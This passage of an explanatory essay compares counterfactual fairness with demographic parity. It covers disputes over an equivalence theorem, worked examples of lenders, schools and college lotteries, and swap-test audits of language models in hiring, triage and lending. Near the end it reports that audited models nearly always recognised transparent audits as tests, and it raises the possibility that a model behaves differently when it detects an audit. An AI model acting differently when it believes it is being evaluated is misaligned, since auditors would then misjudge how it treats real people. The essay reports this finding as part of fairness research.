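The two decisions differ, so the outcome is unfair to her. For a woman who preferred history, both passes lead to history, so the decision is the same. Without the deterrent, 50 of the 100 women would have applied to each department and the university would have admitted 40 percent of the women overall, so the deterrent accounts for half of the 20-point gap.

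Definition 7 can't separate the two halves. Department now lies on a path judged unfair, so the definition no longer holds it fixed, and the influence of women's own preferences counts as unfair too. Chiappa and Gillam's definition allows the separation:

| Paths judged unfair | Part of the gap judged unfair | Part permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path only | 0 points | 20 points |
| Direct path and the path through deterrence | 10 points | 10 points |
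| Every path from sex to admission | 20 points | 0 points |

The admission rates are 50 and 30 percent in every row. A survey of applicants might show how many women the department's reputation deterred. Whether the remaining ten points violate the criterion depends on a moral judgment about whether a preference shaped by upbringing should count as the applicant's own.

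## The claim that the two criteria are equivalent

Rosenblatt and Witter conclude that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are "basically equivalent when considered across an entire population". They are right that counterfactual fairness implies parity under ignorability, as the general proof given with the red car example shows. They claim the converse in their Theorem 4, that any predictor satisfying parity becomes counterfactually fair after a trivial modification. If that were right, a lender could achieve counterfactual fairness without a causal model, just by equalising its approval rates. The claim of equivalence matters to them because other researchers tend to dismiss parity as simple and flawed while celebrating counterfactual fairness as new.

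The lender that approves only women born from January to June and men born from July to December satisfies parity without being counterfactually fair. It therefore seems to refute Theorem 4, but whether it does depends on what counts as a modification.

### Theorem 4 and its proof

Counterfactual fairness requires a causal model and estimates of the background variables, and Rosenblatt and Witter supply both in the proof. Let Ŷ′ be a predictor that uses a person's features and group and satisfies parity.

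1. Take the prediction itself as the estimate of the person's background: u = Ŷ′(x, a).
2. Define a new predictor, Ŷ, that receives u and outputs it unchanged.
3. By parity, u has the same distribution in every group, so it is independent of group, as they require of a background variable.
4. Changing the group while holding u fixed leaves the new prediction unchanged: Ŷ(a) = u = Ŷ(a′). So Ŷ is counterfactually fair.

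For the lender that goes by birthdays, u is 1 for approved applicants and 0 for the rest, and half of each sex has u = 1. A woman born in March has u = 1, so the new predictor approves her. To find the decision she would have received as a man, step 4 keeps u at 1, so the predictor approves her again. But the lender worked out u from her sex and birthday, and a man born in March would have had u = 0. The new predictor gives every applicant the same decision as the old one.

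Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a predictor with equal rates can be unfair under a given causal model, citing *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. They reply that in their setting only the predictor is given, and they "can build a causal model of our choice".

### What a free choice of model can establish

The proof doesn't build a full causal model, because it leaves out how the features arise. But we can build one by drawing u from the distribution of predictions, which is the same in both groups, and then drawing the person's features at random from those of actual members of their group whose prediction is u. This model reproduces the recorded features of each group exactly, its background variables are independent of group, and changing a person's group never changes their prediction.

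So if a predictor satisfies parity, it is counterfactually fair in at least one model that has ignorability and fits the data. The converse also holds, by the general proof. This version of the equivalence is correct but much weaker than the one in the paper's title.

For the lender that goes by birthdays, the model absurdly implies that a woman born in March would have been born between July and December if she had been a man. We can't rule this out from a table of birthdays and sexes, but we reject the model because we know that sex doesn't affect when a person is born.

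Another model with ignorability fits the same records. In this model, the features a person would have in one group carry no information about those they would have in the other, and the only fair predictors give everyone the same prediction.

| Predictor based on features and group | Models with ignorability that fit the data and make it fair |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone the same chance | All |
| Satisfies parity but treats people differently | At least one, but not all |
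| Violates parity | None |

Parity alone therefore doesn't establish that a predictor is fair in the true model.

### Silva's reply

In a 2024 reply, Silva describes the mistake in the proof as reification, which here means treating a computed quantity as if it were a cause. Background variables help to produce a person's features, whereas the u of Theorem 4 is computed from those features. Calling it a background variable doesn't establish what the features would have been in another group. Silva contrasts this with the Level 2 method of Kusner and colleagues, in which the modeller first postulates hidden causes from "explicit domain knowledge" and then estimates them. The mistake is common, and Silva admits to having made it too.

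Silva is also unsure what "basically" means. Since Ŷ and Ŷ′ are equal for every person, the theorem would imply that any predictor with equal rates is already counterfactually fair, even if its designer never considered a hidden variable.

The freedom to choose a model also works against the theorem. Given a predictor that satisfies parity, Silva observes, an adversary can choose a different model that explains the data equally well and in which the predictor is unfair. (A coin toss is an exception, because it is fair in every model.)

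### Two scores for every person

Silva supports this with a counterexample in which ignorability holds. Each person has two potential test scores, X<sub>0</sub> in group 0 and X<sub>1</sub> in group 1, and we only ever observe the one for their actual group. The two scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The predictor standardises the observed score within the person's group:

Ŷ = (X − μ<sub>A</sub>) / σ<sub>A</sub>,

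where μ<sub>A</sub> and σ<sub>A</sub> are the group's mean and standard deviation. (The Listing 1 benchmark of Rosenblatt and Witter does much the same to the predictions of a regression.) The result is standard normal in both groups, so it satisfies parity for every ρ.

Suppose both potential scores are standard normal, so that Ŷ is the observed score. A school passes everyone who scores above 0, which is half of each group. A student in group 0 scores 1 and passes. Given that score, the score she would have had in group 1 is normal with mean ρ and variance 1 − ρ². If ρ is 0.5, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so she would have had a 28 percent chance of failing in group 1. Her actual chance of failing is zero, so the rule is not counterfactually fair.

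For a student with a score of x, the counterfactual mean is ρx. (Silva gives this formula for scores with a mean of 1, but it is correct only when the mean is 0.)

| Correlation ρ | Pass rate in each group | Chance that a student who scored 1 would have failed in the other group | Share of all results that would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 2% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 28% | 33% |
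| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 50% | 72% | 67% |
| −1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Every row fits the same data. Even a trial that assigned students to groups at random couldn't reveal ρ, because each student would still have only one score.

Kusner and colleagues warned about cases like the last row when they explained why they wanted a counterfactual definition. A simpler causal criterion would require the pass rate to be the same if everyone were placed in group 0 as if everyone were placed in group 1. They object that this constrains only an average, so a rule could satisfy it while discriminating strongly against half of the individuals and strongly in favour of the other half. Under ignorability, the two rates are the groups' actual pass rates, so the objection also applies to parity. When ρ is −1, half of group 0 pass but would have failed in group 1, while the other half fail but would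 have passed.

One could answer that effects rarely balance this exactly in practice. Kusner and colleagues call this "a counterfactual claim in disguise", because it is about what would have happened to the same people.

### When parity is enough

In the first row of the table, everyone would have had the same score in either group, and the school's rule is fair. Silva examines a similar case, with the equation X = A + ε and the same error term ε for a person in every group. Suppose an analyst considers only linear predictors, λ<sub>1</sub>A + λ<sub>2</sub>X + λ<sub>3</sub>. Substituting for X gives

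(λ<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>)A + λ<sub>2</sub>ε + λ<sub>3</sub>.

The predictor is independent of A only if λ<sub>1</sub> = −λ<sub>2</sub>, so under parity it must be λ<sub>2</sub>(X − A) + λ<sub>3</sub>. This depends only on ε and is counterfactually fair.

The analyst needs the equation as well as the group rates to conclude that counterfactual fairness holds. As Silva puts it, parity implies counterfactual fairness under strong causal assumptions, which is a far less interesting result than if parity implied it without them. The implication fails if each person has a separate error term for each group.

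The equivalence also depends on the restriction to linear predictors. Suppose again that everyone would have the same score in either group, and that the school passes members of group 0 with scores above 0 and members of group 1 with scores below 0. Half of each group passes, but every student would have had the opposite result in the other group. A school can rule this out by setting a minimum score for each group and passing everyone who reaches it. If ignorability holds and everyone would keep the same rank within their group, equal pass rates then imply counterfactual fairness, because each student would get the same result in either group. But the assumption about ranks is itself counterfactual, and the school can't check it.

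### Only a lottery is fair

If ρ lies strictly between −1 and 1, no choice of pass marks will make the school's rule counterfactually fair. Any counterfactually fair rule that uses only the score and the group must give everyone the same chance of passing.

Let h<sub>0</sub>(x) and h<sub>1</sub>(x) be the chances of passing with a score of x in groups 0 and 1.

1. Fairness to group 0 requires h<sub>0</sub>(X<sub>0</sub>) to equal the average of h<sub>1</sub>(X<sub>1</sub>) given X<sub>0</sub>. Fairness to group 1 requires the same with the groups exchanged.
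2. By the law of total variance, the variance of h<sub>1</sub>(X<sub>1</sub>) is the variance of that average plus whatever variance remains, on average, once X<sub>0</sub> is known. So h<sub>0</sub>(X<sub>0</sub>) varies no more than h<sub>1</sub>(X<sub>1</sub>). Exchanging the groups shows that it varies no less either.
3. The two variances are therefore equal, and no variance remains once X<sub>0</sub> is known. In other words, X<sub>0</sub> determines h<sub>1</sub>(X<sub>1</sub>).
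4. But X<sub>0</sub> does not determine X<sub>1</sub>, which can still take any value. So h<sub>1</sub> must be the same for every score, and h<sub>0</sub>, as its average, must be the same constant.

For a numerical prediction, the same argument applies to the chance that the prediction exceeds any given level.

This explains why the posterior mean fails in the law school with a single noisy test. If a student's luck carries over to the other group but counts twice as much there, the student's two potential scores have correlation 0.95, so no prediction that depends on the observed score can be exactly fair. A prediction based on both potential scores, such as their sum, would be fair for any ρ, but the school sees only one.

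The change at ρ = 1 is abrupt. When ρ is 1, the school can use any minimum score that is the same for both groups. When it is 0.99, only a lottery will do, even though few results would change. A relaxed definition avoids this. Rosenblatt and Witter use one from earlier work, under which a predictor is approximately fair if

P( |Ŷ(a) − Ŷ(a′)| ≤ ε | X = x, A = a ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ε is now the largest difference that counts as negligible and δ is the tolerated chance of a larger one. Take the student who scored 1, and let ε be 0.3. Her score in the other group would have been within 0.3 of her actual score with probability 97 percent if ρ is 0.99, but only 23 percent if ρ is 0.5. So the relaxed definition separates good predictors from bad ones where the exact definition rejects both, but to apply it the school would still need to know ρ.

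### College places by lottery

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* proves a similar result, Theorem 2, for features with finitely many possible values. Let Z stand for whatever group membership doesn't affect, such as age. The theorem has two conditions besides every combination of features occurring in the population:

- Z stays the same when a person's group changes.
- Among people with any given features, a positive share would have had any other given combination in the other group, as long as Z is the same.

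A counterfactually fair admissions rule can then depend only on Z. If the college knows only each applicant's race and test score, and race affects the score, the rule must give every applicant the same chance of admission.

The argument for this last case starts with the applicants who have the best chance of admission. Suppose they belong to group 0 and their chance is 80 percent. Fairness requires the chances they might have had in group 1 to average 80 percent too. Nobody's chance is higher than that, so all of those chances must be exactly 80 percent. Since any score in group 1 was possible for them, everyone in group 1 has an 80 percent chance. The counterfactual chance of every other applicant in group 0 is an average over group 1, so it is also 80 percent, and fairness requires their actual chance to match it.

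An appendix relaxes the second condition. Suppose a change of group could raise or lower a score by one point or leave it unchanged, but do nothing more. A chain of such changes still links every score to every other, and the college still has to hold a lottery. (The appendix also treats continuous scores, but under conditions that the correlated normal scores above don't meet, so that case needs its own proof.)

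The second condition fails if a change of race would shift every applicant's score by the same amount. The college can then set two minimum scores that differ by that amount, and its rule will be fair. The paper describes uniform shifts as the exception, because the effect of race on test scores probably varies from person to person.

If the college also knows applicants' ages, and age has no causal connection to race, a fair rule can select by age but must ignore the test score. The lender that approved everyone over thirty used this kind of rule.

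The paper illustrates the result with a simulated pool of 100,000 applicants to a college that can admit half of them. A third belong to a target group with fewer educational opportunities, which lowers their preparation and test scores. The college sees only race and test score, and it wants students who will graduate and a diverse class. The best counterfactually fair policy is to admit every applicant with probability one half. A path-specific criterion that forbids only the influence race has on admission through educational opportunities and then test scores leads to the same lottery.

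The lottery admits about 16,700 members of the target group. Other policies in the simulation produced both more graduates and a more diverse class than the lottery. The college could keep the same number of places for each group but give them to the group's highest scorers, who are more likely to graduate. This would raise the number of graduates without changing diversity. The college could then move a few places to the target group and still have more graduates than under the lottery.

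The first of these changes also satisfies demographic parity, because the college admits the top half of each group. Parity therefore allows a policy that the exact form of counterfactual fairness forbids, and that policy better serves the college's own goals. However, the comparison is based only on graduation and diversity, so it can't settle the question for someone who values equal treatment of individuals for its own sake.

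The lottery is necessary because the simulation's test score depends on the product of opportunity and preparation. The score is 50, plus 4 points for each unit of opportunity or preparation, plus their product, plus luck. Belonging to the target group lowers both opportunity and preparation by one unit. Without the product, changing an applicant's race would always move the score by 8 points, and admitting the top half of each group would be counterfactually fair. The product makes the change differ between applicants, so this policy is not counterfactually fair.

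### Teal and Lucas

Rosenblatt and Witter say that for some causal models, counterfactual fairness is incompatible with their aim of preserving the order within each group. They offer Proposition 9 as proof.

Their example has two people, Teal and Lucas. Height is the protected attribute and charm is a hidden variable. A coin toss decides which of the two is charming. The algorithm predicts success for a short person who is charming and for a tall person who is not.

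| | Teal, if short | Lucas, if short | Teal, if tall | Lucas, if tall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas is charming | Failure | Success | Success | Failure |
| Teal is charming | Success | Failure | Failure | Success |

Each person has an even chance of a favourable prediction at either height, so the algorithm satisfies the definition of counterfactual fairness. But the two people's ranking when both are tall is the reverse of their ranking when both are short.

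Silva objects that the example makes one person's charm depend on the other's, while counterfactual fairness considers each person separately. Silva also finds it unclear which original ranking the algorithm is supposed to preserve.

The example works only if nothing observed reveals who is charming. If a recorded feature revealed it, the definition would compare certain success at one height with certain failure at the other, and the algorithm would be unfair. Even without such a feature, the algorithm fails the stricter version of the definition that Kusner and colleagues mention. The dependence between the two people is not essential, since separate coin tosses would also give each of them an even chance.

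The example also does not show that the two aims are mutually exclusive. In the same model, an algorithm that predicted success for whoever is charming, regardless of height, would be counterfactually fair and would rank the two people in the same order at either height. Proposition 9 shows only that a counterfactually fair algorithm may change the order.

Rosenblatt and Witter add that the proposition does not refute Theorem 4, because the theorem's proof uses "a trivial causal model". Silva thinks the proposition does refute the theorem. Either way, Rosenblatt and Witter's remark amounts to conceding the main point of the dispute, that the two benchmarks they recommend are counterfactually fair in a model invented for the purpose and may be unfair in the true one.

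### Two loan officers

People who disagree about the true model may also make different decisions. In *Implementing Causal Perception*, Álvarez (2026) simulated two loan officers with the German Credit data. The officers' causal graphs differ only in that the first has an arrow directly from gender to credit risk. In both graphs, gender affects savings, housing and the size of the loan. Each officer's model was trained on 700 past applicants, then assessed 300 new ones and approved those with at least a 70 percent predicted chance of being a good risk.

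| | With the direct arrow | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 24% | 43.8% |
| Men approved | 83.3% | 60.8% |
| Gap, women minus men | −59 points | −17 points |
| Gap if all the applicants were women and then all were men, according to the officer's own model | −15 points | +4 points |

The officers disagreed about 65 of the 300 applicants, or 21.7 percent. There was almost no reason to prefer either officer on accuracy. The first officer's model had a 56.3 percent chance of ranking a good risk above a bad one and the second's had a 55.5 percent chance, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

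Officers who accept the same graph can still disagree about the strength of an arrow. Álvarez estimated the direct effect of gender at 0.383 on the model's scale, but the 95 percent confidence interval also included 0.003, which is practically no effect.

Each officer's model also made that officer's decisions, so the experiment does not compare two verdicts on a single rule. The gaps in the last row also do not test counterfactual fairness in the strict sense, because they are averages over all the applicants, and opposite effects on different people could cancel out. The Gaussian example is therefore better evidence that the verdict on a fixed rule depends on the model. Álvarez does show that the choice between two plausible models, which the data barely distinguish, can change a fifth of the decisions.

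Álvarez opposes merging such models into one, arguing that bias is always relative to someone's view of how the world works and that the disagreement is itself worth measuring. Kusner and colleagues suggest the more practical course of requiring approximate counterfactual fairness in all the competing models at once. Silva favours calculating bounds. In the school with the pass mark of 0, for example, the student who scored 1 might have had any chance of failing in the other group, from 0 to 100 percent. If the school can defend assuming that ρ is at least 0.5, her chance would have been at most 28 percent.

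## Résumé screening: tests that swap only the group label

The two loan officers disagreed because they used different causal models. Many auditors avoid that problem by using no causal model. They change the group label, name or pronoun in a person's record, leave everything else alone, and check whether the output changes. If f(x, a) is the output for someone with features x in group a, the system passes this swap test when

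f(x, a) = f(x, a′)

for all features x and every pair of groups.

This condition is often called counterfactual fairness. *CAFP*, the paper on averaging a model's predictions over both groups, quotes Kusner and colleagues' definition, then adopts the swap condition as a "simplified and operational version" for systems without a causal model. *Fairness*, a module of Google's machine learning course, defines counterfactual fairness as giving the same prediction to two examples that are "identical in all respects" except group.

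The 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness lets the features change with the group, whereas the swap test keeps them fixed even where group membership affected them. The two conditions are equivalent for a predictor whose features don't depend causally on group.

### Five years of experience

Suppose a screener accepts every applicant with at least five years of experience, and 50 percent of applicants in group 1 have that much, compared with 35 percent in group 0. Swapping the group label on a résumé changes no decision, because the screener never uses the label. But group 0's acceptance rate is still only 35/50 = 0.70 times group 1's.

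American employment practice judges such ratios by the four-fifths rule in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Each group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate, so the screener would have to accept at least 40 of every 100 applicants from group 0. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) calls a procedure that fails this rule "presumptively suspect". Demographic parity is stricter and requires a ratio of 1.

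Whether the screener is counterfactually fair in the original sense depends on why the groups differ in experience. Suppose past discrimination by employers left everyone in group 0 with exactly one year less experience than they would have had in group 1, and the groups otherwise have the same background. Then 15 of every 100 applicants in group 0 have between four and five years of experience but would have had at least five in group 1. The screener rejects them but would have accepted them in group 1, so it violates the 2017 definition. In that case, the unequal rates are not a counterexample to the theorem that counterfactual fairness and ignorability imply parity.

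Now suppose group has no effect on experience, but the company's advertisements reached more experienced people in group 1. The screener then satisfies the 2017 definition but still passes the groups at different rates, like the lender that approves by age.

A counterfactually fair screener can also fail the swap test. Suppose everyone in group 0 lost a year of experience to discrimination, so the company requires five years from group 1 and four from group 0. Everyone then gets the decision they would have received had they belonged to the other group, but swapping only the label on a résumé changes the result for anyone with at least four but less than five years of experience.

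| Rule | Effect of group on experience | Swap test | 2017 definition | Accepted, group 1 and group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years for everyone | Group 0 loses a year | Passes | Fails | 50% and 35% |
| Five years for everyone | None | Passes | Passes | 50% and 35% |
| Five years for group 1, four for group 0 | Group 0 loses a year | Fails | Passes | 50% and 50% |

Likewise, of the insurers' regressions in the Red Car example, the one on colour alone passes a swap test and the counterfactually fair one fails it.

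Holding the features fixed can also produce unrealistic records. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) points out that a record with a new race and the old zip code may describe a rare combination where housing is segregated. It instead matches each borrower with someone from the other group who has similar finances, and does not claim that the match is a causal counterfactual. Matching makes the comparison more realistic, but it still holds finances fixed even where group membership affected them.

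### What a swap can detect

The swap test treats the direct path from group to decision as unfair and permits every path through the recorded features. In the Berkeley case, nobody could resubmit the 1973 applications with a different sex, so a hidden cause of both department choice and admission made the direct effect hard to establish. An auditor can run that experiment on software, so the test needs no causal model. It also doesn't need true outcomes or access to the system's internals.

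Comparing individual applicants can work where group rates are unavailable. A Google course gives the example of 100 college applicants, only six of whom have a recorded group. Six is too few to compare acceptance rates, but enough to check whether two equally qualified applicants from different groups got the same decision. The course also warns that correcting the decisions for a few such pairs may leave wider bias in place.

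Swapping the group label can also reveal discrimination when acceptance rates are equal. Suppose 70 percent of group 0 and 50 percent of group 1 have at least five years of experience. A screener requires five years from group 1 but seven from group 0, so that it accepts half of each group. Parity holds, but 20 of every 100 applicants in group 0 are rejected and would be accepted if only their label changed. Researchers have long tested employers in this way, by sending out matched résumés under different names.

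The test covers only the cues that the auditor changes. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) trains models with a program that swaps words such as "she" and "he", or "black" and "white", but leaves names alone. A model could be consistent under those swaps and still treat Emily and Lakisha differently.

### Group gaps after averaging

*CAFP* shows how much of a group gap can survive when a system passes the swap test exactly, as its averaged predictions do. The paper proves that parity follows if the features are independent of group. (It also assumes groups of equal size, which the proof doesn't need.)

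In real data, features are rarely independent of group. The paper tested the method on Adult with sex as the protected attribute, COMPAS with race, and German Credit with age. The table gives the gap in positive predictions, in percentage points, before and after averaging. XGBoost, like a random forest, combines many decision trees.

| Data | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
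| Adult | 18.7 → 11.6 | 19.3 → 18.4 | 18.5 → 16.5 |
| COMPAS | 23.6 → 16.3 | 18.3 → 13.4 | 18.2 → 14.1 |
| German Credit | 10.7 → 5.1 | 6.0 → 4.3 | 7.0 → 4.1 |

Averaging reduced accuracy by at most 0.7 points. All nine averaged predictors passed the swap test but still favoured one group. Gaps in error rates also remained. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the average gap in true and false positive rates fell from 20.3 to 13.1 points.

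The largest improvement reported on Adult is doubtful. According to the same paper, giving everyone the opposite sex label changes the logistic regression's gap from 18.7 to 17.8 points. A person's averaged prediction lies between their predictions under the two labels, and in a logistic regression the label moves everyone's prediction in the same direction. With the same cut-off, the gap after averaging must therefore be between 17.8 and 18.7 points, not the reported 11.6.

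*CAFP* also claims that the equalized-odds gap after averaging is at most half the average effect of a swap. If so, any model that ignores the group label would satisfy equalized odds. The lender that approves by age is a counterexample, because it ignores sex but fails equalized odds.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a scoring system tested on COMPAS. Only 2.7 percent of decisions depended on the protected attribute, yet the selection ratio was 0.645, well below the four-fifths threshold.

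### Language models and matched pairs

Swap tests suit language models, which read a résumé or a medical note as text that an auditor can easily edit. Audits of this kind usually submit every record under both labels. The two groups in the audit then have exactly the same features, whatever the groups look like outside it. For a yes-or-no answer,

gap between groups = (pairs that favour group 1 − pairs that favour group 0) / all pairs.

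If no answer changes, the gap is zero. Swap consistency therefore always implies parity within matched pairs, and the five-year screener would score perfectly on both measures.

Group fairness does not imply counterfactual fairness, because changes in opposite directions can cancel. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) tested three models that can reason in writing before they answer. They sampled 5,000 records from each of three datasets, including Adult, turned each record into a short description, and changed only the group label and any pronouns. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B reasoned about who earned more than $50,000, its answers differed in 667 of 4,999 pairs, or 13.3 percent. It predicted a high income for only the man in 348 of these pairs and for only the woman in 319, so the overall rates of high-income predictions for men and women differed by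 just 0.6 percentage points.

That figure is the net effect of the label, not the gap between the actual women and men in Adult, whose jobs and working hours also differ. Reasoning increased the share of changed answers for every model on every dataset, but the gap grew in four of the nine model-dataset combinations, shrank in four and stayed the same in one.

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found the same cancellation in hiring. They had four language models write roughly 980,000 summaries of synthetic résumés. Each résumé appeared under eight names that suggested different combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and one that evaluated the applicant's fit for the job. Two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, then acted as judges and scored applicants from 1 to 10. The figures below use 6 as the pass mark.

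| What the judges read | Name pairs with different decisions, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma as judges | Differences between the eight groups |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6% and 2.9% | Statistically significant |
| Only the evaluative sentence | 8.8% and 10.2% | Negligible |

The evaluative sentence looks fairer if we compare only group scores, but the résumé looks fairer if we count changed decisions. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) found the same conflict among systems that retrieve résumés, where the fairest system by a group measure was not the fairest by a swap measure.

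### Changes that the label did not cause

Language models can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so a changed answer may not be an effect of the label. The 2017 definition compares the probability of each output, so random variation alone doesn't violate it. A test that runs each version only once counts that variation as unfairness. Nghiem and colleagues found that in 72 to 88 percent of the cases where a new name sharply changed the tone of an evaluation, a second run with the name unchanged also changed it sharply.

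The problem is more serious in *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of emergency triage. Five models assigned one of five urgency levels to 9,346 patient records from a Boston hospital, once with the original gender and once with the other gender and a matching first name. The gap in the table is the difference between the shares of women and men assigned to the two most urgent levels.

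| Model | Level changed after the swap | Level changed with name, age and gender removed | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 2.1 points |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.4 points |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.2 points |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.7 points |

Young and Matthews soundly conclude that parity and swap consistency are distinct properties. They also conclude that all five models are systematically sensitive to gender, but their own results weaken that claim. After they removed name, age and gender and made the pronouns neutral, the two versions of each record should have been identical. Three of the models still changed their answers about as often as before, or more often. Most of those changes were probably random. Young and Matthews measured random variation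 directly only for Gemini, which changed 2 of 499 answers when given the same input twice.

The direction of the changes is better evidence of bias. When DeepSeek's answers differed, it rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. For chest pain the ratio was 9.1, from 91 changes against women and 10 against men. With the identifying details removed, the overall ratio was 1.00. If the small gaps in the last column include both versions of each record, they are less reassuring than they look, because the women and men then have identical symptoms by design.

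A model may also behave differently when it detects an audit. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and triage, changing only the applicants' names. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant effect after correction for multiple testing, but the models nearly always identified the more transparent audits as tests.

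### Swapping more than the label

A language model can pass a name-swap test and still produce unequal approval rates among real applicants. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) studied a model that approved mortgages at practically the same rate for typically Black and typically White names with the same credit profile. The model also approved applicants with high credit scores more often. If the scores of actual Black and White applicants differ, their approval rates will too, as with the five-year screener.

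An auditor can move closer to the 2017 definition by also changing features that group membership affects. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) gave four language models 8,373 financial profiles from real American mortgage applications, presenting each profile once with a neighbourhood where most residents belonged to minorities and once with a matched neighbourhood where most were White. Three of the models rejected the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often, by up to 20.6 percentage points. Swapping race labels while keeping each address fixed would miss this effect. But changing the neighbourhood is only a partial counterfactual, because income and debts stay the same, and deciding which of them should change again requires a causal model.
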